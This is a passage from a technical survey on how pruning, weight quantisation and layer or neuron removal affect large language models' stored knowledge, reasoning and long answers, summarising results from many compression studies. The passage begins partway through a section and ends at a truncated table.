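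The reasoning score also needs correcting for guessing. On the four-option science test, the unpruned model scored 33.3% and the pruned one 23.3%, which is no better than chance. Without the correction, this counts as 70% retained. On both sets of maths problems, where lucky guesses are rare, the model kept only about 25% of its score. Reasoning still comes out worse than knowledge, but a fairer comparison for this model is 43% of knowledge retained against 25% of reasoning, rather than 84% against 40%.

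The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. A pruned model could instead retain the right answer weakly, well enough to pick it from a list but not to produce it unprompted. In the associative memory from the previous section, even a very noisy output was closer to the right value than to any other stored value. Similarly, a model can choose correctly among four options even if the right one scores only slightly higher than the others.

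Kurz and colleagues tested both forms of recall in the same pruned models. With half its weights removed by Wanda, the multilingual model Aya 23 8B kept 77% of its above-chance score on the English MMLU questions. On English questions that it had to answer in its own words, without any supporting text, its score for word overlap with the correct answers fell from 32.1 to 17.0, or 53% of its original value. Llama 3 8B also kept 53% on these questions. The two tests cover different facts, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner experiment would ask for the same facts in both formats. Still, the result supports Jin and colleagues' finding that recall is fragile when a model must produce the answer itself.

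| Model and pruning method (half the weights removed) | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, above chance | Answers in its own words | School maths problems | Competition maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda | 66% | 43% | – | 25% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 79% | 64% | – | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda | 93% | 90% | – | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 93% | 89% | – | 86% | 57% |
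| Aya 23 8B, Wanda | 88% | 77% | 53% | – | – |

Multiple-choice scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In experiments by Kurz and colleagues, the unpruned Llama 3 8B scored only 31.4% on the English MMLU questions, and every pruned version scored higher, up to 48.2%. Deleting weights can't have added knowledge, so the unpruned model was probably handling the question format badly.

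### Long answers

Long solutions give a model more chances to go wrong. If a pruned model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will solve about 60% of ten-step problems but only about 36% of twenty-step problems. A small loss of accuracy at each step can therefore look like a collapse in reasoning. Qwen's results fit this pattern. It kept about 87% of its score on school maths problems but only 56% on competition problems, which tend to need longer solutions but are also harder in other ways.

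Cheng and colleagues prevented such errors from building up by giving each model the correct preceding tokens at every step of a solution and recording the probability it gave to the correct next token. They report the change in the model's loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.1 nats means the typical probability of a correct token falls by about 10%, and an increase of 1 nat divides it by about 2.7.

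They first removed 30% of the weights from twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Some series of models lost most on maths, code or question answering, while others had a different order, and the size of the losses varied about a hundredfold. In a more controlled set of models called Pythia, losses on maths and code followed the same general formula:

extra loss = A × (share of weights removed / 0.3)^γ

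A is the extra loss when 30% of the weights are removed. It depends on the model's size, how much text it was trained on and how well it performed before pruning. The exponent γ sets how quickly the extra loss grows as more weights are removed. Curves of this kind did not fit the results for question answering, where pruning reduced the loss at some sparsities and increased it at others.

So when errors can't accumulate, maths is not always the first ability to fail. This supports the idea that answer length explains part of the gap that von Rad and colleagues found. The evidence is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues mostly used a cruder method, which deletes the smallest weights without considering their inputs. When they used Wanda instead, the losses of two of their Pythia test models barely changed, by at most 0.06 nats. Their questions also required the model to combine several facts,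 so they don't test recall alone. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers, since in the same team's distillation tests loss sometimes fell without any gain in exactly correct answers.

### Models that reason but fail to stop

Some pruned models find the right answer but then fail to give it. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. They used SparseGPT, calibrated on examples of reasoning, and allowed the models up to 16,384 tokens per problem.

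The results below are for competition maths problems that the unpruned version of a model with 7 billion weights had solved.

| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Ran out of tokens without finishing | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Going from 50% to 60% sparsity lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and 13 of those came from runs that never finished. At 60% sparsity, the model was still right in 93.5% of the runs it finished. That figure is probably a little high, because the problems it failed to finish may have been the harder ones.

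About 41% of the unfinished runs at 60% sparsity contained the right answer, which typically appeared after 13% of the text, or roughly 2,100 tokens. The model then kept generating checks, expressions of doubt and repetition until it reached the token limit. Giving models four times as many tokens produced at most three more correct solutions in any setting.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the pruned models could still predict when to stop reasoning. They gave each one the unpruned model's reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to the end marker at the point where the unpruned model had stopped. For the 7-billion-weight model, this probability was still over 90% at 60% sparsity, but fell to about 4% at 70%. When the model at 60% sparsity wrote its own reasoning, however, it often got stuck in loops and rarely reached a state that triggered the end marker. After one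 repetitive paragraph, the chance that the next would also be repetitive was 33%, compared with 3% in the unpruned model.

If 41% of the unfinished runs in the table contained the right answer, failure to stop would account for about 7 of the 22 points of accuracy that the model lost at 60% sparsity. The rest would include wrong answers and problems that the model had not solved before it began to loop.

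An attempt to repair the models suggests that looping accounts for a smaller share of the lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that separated runs that finished from runs that looped, and added it to the stream during generation. In a pruned model with 14 billion weights, this raised average accuracy on maths and coding tests from 44.0% to 47.1%, recovering only 3 of the 28 points lost from the unpruned model's 71.9%. Retraining the surviving weights helped much more on coding problems, raising accuracy from 37.6% to 51.8%, but the training examples came from the unpruned model and may have taught the pruned one new skills. Nguyen and colleagues accept that heavier pruning destroys some ability as well as the control over when to stop.

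A failure of control might also explain an odd result from von Rad and colleagues. When they removed half of the 32 billion weights in a Qwen model, the version pruned with SparseGPT predicted ordinary text better than the one pruned with Wanda. On school maths problems, though, the Wanda version scored 72.6%, slightly above the unpruned model, while the SparseGPT version scored 0.8%. A model that still predicts text so well is unlikely to have lost all of its arithmetic. It may have stopped giving answers in the format the test requires, or there may have been a fault in the test.

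### Calibration text and model family

An ability can also fail early because the calibration text contained little that required it. Von Rad and colleagues pruned LLaMA again with SparseGPT, this time calibrating with maths and science problems instead of the usual web pages. They removed just as many weights, but the model scored 55.0% on school maths problems instead of 36.9%. Its MMLU score also rose, from 48.3% to 56.9%, so it kept 88% of its above-chance score rather than 64%. The only clear decline was on the test of everyday situations, from 71.7% to 70.9%.

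Half of LLaMA's weights could therefore hold much more of both abilities than the first version kept. At least part of the original damage came from which weights the method deleted, not just how many. The new calibration text included training problems from the same maths benchmarks, so the model may also have retained the style of those tests in particular.

Von Rad and colleagues suggest that the field as a whole may have kept the compression methods that protect scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and paid less attention to reasoning, because developers usually check their methods on those tests.

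Kurz and colleagues pruned multilingual models with calibration text in seven languages and found that calibration protects some abilities better than others. When they removed half of Llama 3 8B's weights with SparseGPT, using English calibration text, its perplexity on German text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) rose from 10.7 to 17.0. With German calibration text it rose only to 13.6, which prevented more than half of the increase. German calibration text did little for the recall of facts, though. The model's score on German questions answered without supporting text fell from 27.0 to 8.6 with English calibration text and to 10.3 with German. Chinese calibration text did just as well as German, at 10.4.

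To find out why, they split each layer's output into a language-specific part and a part shared by all the languages. Calibrating on a language reduced the error in the part specific to that language. The error in the shared part stayed about the same whichever language they used, and they suggest that this part carries much of the model's knowledge and reasoning.

Results on the same questions also varied widely by language. With English calibration text, the pruned Llama model kept 58% of its score on English questions, 48% on Spanish ones and only 4% on Arabic ones. With Arabic text, it kept 43% of its Arabic score. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model still had many of the facts after English calibration but had lost its means of expressing them in Arabic, or whether it stores some facts separately for each language.

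The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of text. Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B are of similar size, but after Wanda removed half their weights, Qwen kept 87% of its score on school maths problems and LLaMA kept 25%. That difference is larger than the gap between knowledge and reasoning in either model. Size also mattered among Qwen-3 models pruned in the same way. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, kept 12% of its score on these problems, and one with 14 billion kept 88%.

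### What the order of failure says about storage

Jin and colleagues' proposed explanation is that every independent fact needs some weights of its own, so a model that knows more facts needs more weights. Learning from examples in the prompt might need only one general procedure, which a smaller set of weights could carry out for any task.

The idea that facts take up space is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements of capacity. But a model filled to capacity should lose about 30% of its facts when it loses 30% of its weights, and these models lost only about 5% of their accuracy on trivia questions. They may have had unused capacity, or the facts they lost may have been more obscure than those in trivia quizzes. The second is plausible because pruning scores tend to be higher for weights that are used often.

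The claim that learning from the prompt needs few weights is weaker, because a model with 13 billion weights still has about 4 to 5 billion after 60 to 70% are removed. The experiment shows that the remaining weights are enough for the task, but not whether the task needs all of them or which ones it needs.

An ability can survive heavy pruning without being distributed, because pruning methods choose which weights to delete. Suppose a model relies on 1% of its weights for some ability and has no spare copies. If Wanda gives those weights high scores, it can delete half the model's weights without removing any of them. Another model might spread the same ability over all its weights, with enough redundancy to lose half of them. Both models would pass the same test at 50% sparsity.

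Deleting weights at random could distinguish abilities that depend on particular weights from those that are spread out. If an ability depends on 100 particular weights, the chance that all of them survive the random deletion of half the model's weights is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. An ability that is spread out with enough redundancy would get weaker but still work. Random deletion would also damage general skills such as grammar, so researchers would have to check that the ability had declined more than those skills.

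Von Rad and colleagues pruned one part of LLaMA at a time, choosing its attention layers, its feed-forward layers, or the first or second half of its stack of layers, and removed 9.6% of the model's weights each time. Knowledge scores stayed between 93% and 97% wherever they pruned. Reasoning scores fell to between 10% and 21%, far below the 40% that the same model kept when Wanda removed half of all its weights. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, so the stable knowledge scores are only weak evidence that no single region holds most of the knowledge.

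Comparing the weights that survive different rounds of pruning may be more informative. Kurz and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B with calibration text in English, German and Chinese. In the first layer, the weights chosen for deletion in the matrices that direct attention overlapped by more than 95% across the three languages. The overlap was lower in the matrices that write the results of attention and of the feed-forward network back to the residual stream, especially in the early layers. In these matrices, it was highest in the middle layers and fell again in the later ones. If two pruned versions of a model keep different weights but can recall the same fact, no weight kept by only one version is essential for that fact. This would be better evidence of redundancy than high sparsity alone, but it requires testing both versions on the same individual facts rather than comparing their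 average scores.

Pruning a model to 50% sparsity therefore does little to locate dangerous knowledge that survives it. The remaining weights must be enough to produce the knowledge, but in a model with 8 billion weights, about 4 billion are left to search.

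## What rounding the weights shows about stored knowledge

Quantisation changes nearly every weight slightly, whereas pruning removes some weights and can leave the rest untouched. A model that still recalls a fact after pruning doesn't need the removed weights to do so, while recall after quantisation shows that the fact doesn't depend on the weights' exact values. Because small changes to the weights can leave a fact intact, rounding can also undo the small edits made by an unlearning method.

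If a model's weights follow a bell curve and each group of 128 shares a rounding step (a common arrangement), the basic rounding rule with 4 bits gives an average squared error of about 1% of the average squared weight. Each bit removed doubles the step and quadruples the squared error, to about 4% with 3 bits and 16% with 2. Deleting the smallest half of the weights gives an error of about 7%. Rounding and deletion overlap a little, because rounding turns the smallest weights into zeros (about 14% of all weights with 4 bits, and 27% with 3).

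### GPTQ and AWQ

Most of the experiments below use one of two methods that improve on plain rounding. One of them, GPTQ, works much like SparseGPT. It rounds a layer's weights in turn, and offsets the resulting error in the layer's output on the calibration text by adjusting the weights it hasn't yet rounded.

AWQ uses the calibration text to find the inputs that tend to be large, since errors in the weights that multiply them do the most harm. It scales those weights up before rounding and reverses the scaling afterwards. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 normally rounds to 0.2. Doubling it gives 0.468, which rounds to 0.5, and halving that gives 0.25, so the error falls from 0.034 to 0.016. This works as long as the larger weight doesn't force the whole group to use a bigger step.

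### Where the loss begins

With either method, models usually lose little performance at 4 bits and much more at 3. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on three sets of maths problems, a science test and a programming test. The table gives average accuracy for one family of models.

| Weights in the model | 16 bits | 4 bits (AWQ / GPTQ) | 3 bits (AWQ / GPTQ) |
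|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 47.4% / 46.6% | 32.1% / 38.1% |
| 7 billion | 63.3% | 62.2% / 63.9% | 56.5% / 58.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 69.9% / 70.3% | 66.6% / 69.1% |
| 32 billion | 74.5% | 73.7% / 72.7% | 71.3% / 69.7% |

Going from 4 bits to 3 roughly quadruples the squared rounding error, but under AWQ the smallest model's loss grew twelvefold, from 1.4 points to 16.6. Small errors in a model's scores for possible next tokens usually leave the same token ranked first. Once the errors are as large as the gaps between the leading tokens' scores, different tokens start to rank first.

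Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* that rounding weights to 2 bits made models with fewer than 2 billion weights collapse on every kind of task. At the same precision, models with at least 4 billion weights could keep much of their memory for facts only if the weights were rounded in small groups and with enough calibration text, and their reasoning failed whatever the settings.

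### Memory, application and reasoning

Zhou and colleagues also measured how strongly precision affects different abilities. They used GPTQ to quantise Qwen3 and Llama-3 models in 293 configurations and sorted 14 tests into three groups. Memorisation tests require the model to produce a fact, such as a name or date. Application tests cover exam questions and common sense, and reasoning tests cover maths and questions that combine several facts.

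For each group they fitted a formula to the results at 3, 4 and 8 bits:

−ln(accuracy) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

Accuracy here excludes the score expected from guessing. N is the number of weights in the model, B the number of bits, C the number of calibration samples and G the number of weights that share a step. The exponent β measures sensitivity to precision, and a more negative value means a greater loss from rounding. For scale, the table also shows the formula's result for an ability that scores 60% at 4 bits.

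| | Memorisation | Application | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, exponent β | −0.964 | −0.982 | −1.356 |
| Qwen3, accuracy at 3 bits | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama-3, exponent β | −1.596 | −1.462 | −1.645 |
| Llama-3, accuracy at 3 bits | 48% | 49% | 47% |

Reasoning is the most sensitive to rounding in both families, but the differences are small. In Llama-3, the 95% confidence intervals for the three exponents overlap, so the order could be due to chance. Sensitivity depends more on the model family than on the kind of ability.

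Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning suffers most because rounding errors build up over a long chain of steps. Their tests are poorly suited to showing this, because four of the five reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and in their setup the model scores the listed options rather than writing out a solution. Errors could still build up from layer to layer, but that would affect the memorisation tests too.

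### Whether errors build up over long answers

Tests with long written answers give the idea some support. When Liu and colleagues used AWQ to round the 7-billion-weight model to 3 bits, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.0% on school maths problems and from 45.0% to 30.0% on competition problems, which take longer to solve. But competition problems are also harder, so a model may have less margin for error at each step.

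The 4-bit results are evidence against rounding errors building up steadily over a long solution. Solutions to the competition problems can run to more than 10,000 tokens, yet the model with 32 billion weights scored 61.7% on them both before and after AWQ rounded it to 4 bits. The GPTQ version scored 53.3%, though with only 120 problems the gap could be partly noise. Errors need not build up, partly because a model writes whole tokens. If rounding changes the probability of "7" from 98% to 96%, the model will still usually write "7", and the next step then starts from the same text as it would have without rounding.

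In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong when rounding does cause serious damage. They used AWQ to round a model with 1.5 billion weights to 3 bits. Its accuracy on 500 maths problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average answer grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. They then used another AI model to sort the wrong answers by cause, after checking that it agreed with human judgements more than 95% of the time.

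The unrounded model gave 72 wrong answers. In 19 of these, it had reached the correct solution and then abandoned it. The rounded model gave 265 wrong answers, including 139 of that kind. Abandoned solutions therefore account for 120 of the 193 extra errors, or 62%. This share depends heavily on the rounding method. With GPTQ at 3 bits, only 20 of the roughly 70 extra errors were abandoned solutions.

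Lotfi and colleagues gave the rounded and unrounded versions of the model the same text and compared their next-token probabilities to find out which choices rounding disturbs. Because the preceding text was identical, earlier mistakes in the answer could not explain the differences. The probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. They also differed most where the unrounded model was already uncertain about the next token.

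Lowering the scores of 50 words that express hesitation raised the accuracy of the model rounded with AWQ by up to 14.2 points, a little over a third of the 38.6 points it had lost. Like the pruned models that found an answer but failed to stop, this model had kept more of its mathematical ability than its accuracy showed. Logical mistakes and faulty arithmetic account for part of the remaining loss. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both kinds of failure after heavier rounding, with 2-bit models falling into loops either before or after finding an answer.

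Errors accumulate when a model passes its rounded internal numbers from one step to the next. *STEPQuant* (2026) studies models that keep a running summary of the text and update it with every token. Rounding that summary to 4 bits made one model write about 63,000 tokens per competition problem, close to the limit, and get almost none right. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar build-up in models that apply the same layers repeatedly. But in an ordinary language model with rounded weights, the better explanation for most of the damage is that rounding changes decisions that were already close.

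### Why longer training can make rounding more harmful

A model's training also affects how much precision it needs. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small models on different amounts of text, rounded them with GPTQ and measured the increase in loss. It followed this formula:

extra loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits after rounding, and C, a, b and g are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the extra loss depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. The formula implies that further training beyond some point makes the rounded model worse, even though it improves the original.

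Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so the same amount of rounding destroys more. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that biography models filled to capacity lost more than half of their stored information when rounded to 4 bits. But a longer training run changes more than the amount of text.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) attribute most of the effect to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a public model with 3 billion weights, the damage from rounding rose early in training and then stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers began to lower the learning rate. In the team's own experiments,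 models with 160 million weights suffered similar damage when rounded to 4 bits, whether they had trained on 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

That last result doesn't rule out the idea of fuller weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, the highest of the main capacity estimates, a model with 160 million weights can hold about 580 million bits. That is only 0.06 bits for each of 10 billion tokens, so all of these models may already have been full. Lowering the learning rate also improves a model's predictions, and the model may store more information as its predictions improve.

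Comparisons between equally good models are more informative. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, of two models that predicted text about equally well, the one trained with the higher learning rate lost less from rounding. They also found that averaging the weights of several versions of a model could reduce the damage. In one experiment, before rounding, an averaged model was worse than models trained with a falling learning rate, but after rounding to 3 bits it was better than all of them. If the damage depended mainly on how much a model had learned, models of similar quality should be damaged about equally. Prediction quality is only a rough guide to how much a model stores, but the explanation that fuller weights are more easily damaged looks incomplete at best.

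Alternatively, a falling learning rate may leave a model in a "sharper" position, where small changes to the weights increase the loss more. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested this by adding random noise to the weights of five language models at different stages of training. The noise changed the models' predictions more after the learning rate had fallen. Training methods that aim for flatter positions have so far helped only modestly. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by 10.96% after ordinary training and by 10.20% after the best version of training for flatness.

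Models can also learn to work with coarse weights if they round them throughout training. For such models, Kumar and colleagues treat lower precision as equivalent to having fewer weights, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula. A large model with coarse weights can then match a smaller one with precise weights. The precision that a piece of knowledge needs therefore depends partly on how the model learned it.

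### Weights that a model cannot lose

Deleting certain single weights can ruin a model, although the gradual losses from rounding might suggest that all weights matter about equally. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero reduced average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Deleting 7,000 other very large weights instead reduced accuracy only to 69.2%. The researchers call the weights that do this much damage when deleted "super weights", and found between one and six in each model they listed.

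Rounding rarely exposes such weights, because a very large weight keeps almost the same value. It can do more damage to the other weights in its group by widening the rounding step they share. If the largest weight in a group is 8 rather than 0.8, the 4-bit step is 1 instead of 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes zero instead of 0.2. Yu and colleagues found that plain rounding worked well with much larger groups when they kept the super weight exact and capped the other outliers.

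Not every model has an obvious super weight. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu's team had published. In five others, they deleted the two largest weights they could find and saw no effect. But they chose those weights by size alone, while Yu's team looked for weights that produce a sudden spike in a layer's output, so these five models may have super weights that they missed. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for spikes in four mixture-of-experts models and found true super weights in only one. A related experiment in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed the channel with the largest values in each model, where a channel is one of the numbers in the list that passes between layers. One model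 fell into repetitive loops, while Llama-3.1-8B became only slightly less accurate.

### Why an indispensable weight need not store knowledge

Deleting one super weight in Llama-7B disrupted its answers to questions ranging from science to everyday situations. That weight cannot have held the knowledge behind those answers, because a 16-bit number can carry at most 16 bits of information. The personal details of a single person in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment amounted to about 47.6 bits.

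The weight's role is also the same for every question. Yu and colleagues traced its effect to one extremely large value in the residual stream, which has the same size and position whatever the prompt. A constant can't carry information about whether a question concerns France or Japan. It does help suppress common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most probable word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the large value by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

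Subramanian and colleagues describe super weights as fixed amplifiers. In one model, nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages they tried. Their results also suggest that much of the knowledge remains when super weights are deleted. Deleting two from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, which makes it useless for writing. But its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so it kept about 73% of its above-chance score. Wesel saw a similar pattern in the mixture-of-experts model, which wrote gibberish but still scored above chance on MMLU. In most of the other models that Subramanian's team damaged this way, accuracy fell to chance or close to it, so the test can't show whether their knowledge survived.

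How much weights differ in importance also depends on training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *pQuant*, scored the weights in one layer of an ordinary model with a measure nearly identical to SparseGPT's, and found a small group that mattered far more than the rest. In a model trained from scratch with 1-bit weights, the scores were almost uniform. They suspect that this evenness limits what 1-bit models can do. When they gave such models some 8-bit weights, about 4 to 5% of the total, perplexity was 32% lower than in the best earlier 1-bit models.

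### Precision and location

Rounding can set an upper limit on the precision a model needs to store what it knows. If a model still produces a fact after its weights are rounded to 4 bits, the finer detail in the original weights was unnecessary for that fact. The limit is specific to the model and rounding method, since better rounding or different training might lower it.

Rounding the whole model doesn't show where the fact is stored. In the toy network from the first section, one fact could sit in a single weight of 100 or be spread over a hundred weights of 1. The basic rounding rule would leave both versions unchanged, so the result couldn't be used to distinguish them. If rounding erases the fact, any of the changed weights could be responsible. Researchers could narrow the search by rounding one layer at a time and comparing the loss of that fact with the loss of other facts, but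 they would still have to separate the layers that store the fact from those that only help the model express it.

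## Removing whole layers, neurons and experts

Deleting a whole part of a model, such as a layer, helps locate a fact more precisely than deleting weights scattered across every layer. Llama-2-70B, for example, has 80 layers with almost 0.9 billion weights each. If it can still recall a fact without one of those layers, no weight in that layer is essential for recalling it.

### How a model can skip a layer

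A layer takes in the residual stream x and adds its result f(x), so the next layer receives x + f(x). If the layer is deleted, the next one receives only x. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that this does little harm if f(x) is small compared with x. They expected early layers to be harder to delete, because more layers would then have to work from a slightly wrong input.

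Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by how much it changes the stream's direction:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between x and x + f(x)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer's score is one minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer. Suppose a layer adds a result of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream also has length 1, the score is about 0.29. If the stream has length 10, the score is only about 0.005, although the layer has added the same amount. The stream tends to grow as more layers add to it, so deep layers often get low scores.

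A layer with a low score can still matter for some questions. If "Paris" and "Lyon" are almost equally likely when the residual stream reaches a late layer, a small addition from that layer can change which one the model writes.

### Exam scores after deleting layers

Gromov and colleagues deleted blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They chose the block across which the residual stream's direction changed least, then briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed roughly flat as they deleted more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Simply deleting the deepest layers, apart from the last, worked almost as well after retraining.

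Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence, without retraining. The table compares their results with two methods that keep every layer but make it narrower. Each method removed about a quarter of the weights.

| What was removed | Llama-2-7B: MMLU | Llama-2-7B: summaries | Llama-2-13B: MMLU | Llama-2-13B: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.4 | 19.4 | 55.0 | 23.5 |
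| Whole layers (ShortGPT) | 44.0 | 0.7 | 54.7 | 17.6 |
| Dimensions of the stream (SliceGPT) | 28.9 | 4.9 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| Connected groups of weights within layers (LLM-Pruner) | 23.3 | 11.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 |

(The introduction to the ShortGPT paper gives 52.2 for the larger model's exam score after pruning, rather than 54.7.)

The smaller model kept nearly all of its exam score after losing whole layers, but it could hardly write a summary. LLM-Pruner reduced exam scores to the level of guessing but preserved more of the ability to summarise. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 17 tasks, where removing layers worked better for classification and narrowing them worked better for generation and reasoning. An exam score alone is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model's ability survives pruning.

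The abrupt collapse in exam scores more likely happened because the deletions eventually broke some step that every question needs, such as matching an answer to one of the listed options, than because the last layer removed held the exam knowledge. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, and one layer is unlikely to have stored what the model knew about all of them. The retrained models also got only gradually worse at predicting web text as more layers were removed, with no jump where exam scores collapsed.

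### Depth and multi-step reasoning

Removing layers harms long calculations much sooner than it harms answers to exam questions. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B, its accuracy on school maths problems began to fall immediately. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found a starker contrast in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 36 layers. Its MMLU score declined slowly, but its score on 30 competition maths problems was close to zero once 10% of its layers were removed. They also varied the limit on the length of its reasoning. The model still performed fairly well with one layer removed, but with two or three removed, raising the limit helped little.

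Performance can fall steeply as more layers are removed. In *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) report results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B in which a single linear step replaced the deleted layers. The model solved 63% of school maths problems with 12.5% of its layers removed, 49% with 18.8% removed and 14% with 25% removed.

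Part of the loss comes from repetitive loops, which Wang and colleagues saw in their pruned models. But Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found damage that loops can't explain. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer, before a loop could start. Deleting a single layer near the middle of the model substantially lowered its accuracy.

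Retraining repaired only some of the damage. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, the model's score on school maths problems fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Training all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to similar problems raised the score to 51.5%. Lighter training on general instructions restored about 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice tests. A version of Minitron with half its layers removed scored only about half the baseline on school maths problems, even after about 94 billion tokens of further training.

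Depth matters partly because a layer can use only what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If a model works out 7 + 5 before subtracting 6, the subtraction has to happen in a later layer. A model with fewer layers has fewer chances to build on an earlier result before it produces the next token.

Depth isn't the whole explanation, though. He and colleagues found that a distilled student with a narrower stream solved only 9% of school maths problems. They traced the failure to the random starting values of the matrices that narrowed the stream, which caused the student to use too few of the stream's directions. Better starting values recovered much of the lost ability, so the narrower model had the capacity for more reasoning than it had learned.

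### What a skippable layer may still hold

Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are probably critical for storing knowledge, while deeper layers matter more for complex calculations. The evidence about knowledge depends heavily on multiple-choice tests, and Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested the resulting models on the same MMLU questions in two ways.

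When Song and colleagues compared the probabilities of the listed answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate answers to the same questions, deleting middle or deep layers also substantially reduced performance. The difference can't be due to the facts covered, since the questions didn't change. The middle and deep layers were needed for generation either because they helped to express the answer or because they strengthened a memory that was otherwise too weak to produce it.

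Similarity between layers can be just as misleading. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which layers to delete from Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen by a standard measure of similarity between representations raised perplexity by 9.6%. Another test swapped the positions of two layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the layer chosen by this test raised perplexity by only 2.5%. Two layers can affect the residual stream similarly in most texts but differently in others where the difference changes the model's predictions.

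There is also some direct evidence of knowledge in the upper layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how strongly individual training passages affect a model's output, and through which layers. Overall, the influence was spread fairly evenly across the layers, but for memorised passages it was concentrated in the upper ones. Removing upper layers could therefore take away much of a model's ability to quote texts word for word without lowering its exam scores much.

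Some parts of the deep layers seem dispensable, but a layer's average importance is a poor guide to the importance of its individual parts. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing attention heads that mainly attend to the marker at the start of the text usually does little harm, and that these heads are concentrated in deeper layers. But Song and colleagues found that deleting certain single heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on school maths problems by about 60 percentage points, while deleting most of the others had little effect.

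### Removing neurons

Neurons are much smaller units than layers. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra (2025) pruned feed-forward neurons from two Llama-3.2 models. Each of these neurons has 6,144 weights in the smaller model. Every neuron has two sets of incoming weights. Martra measured the difference between the largest and smallest weight in each set, added the two differences, and deleted the neurons with the lowest totals.

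The table shows the results without retraining. All scores are percentages except perplexity, for which lower is better.

| | 1B model: intact | 40% of neurons removed | 60% removed | 3B model: intact | 10% of neurons removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.1 | 26.9 | 25.5 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |
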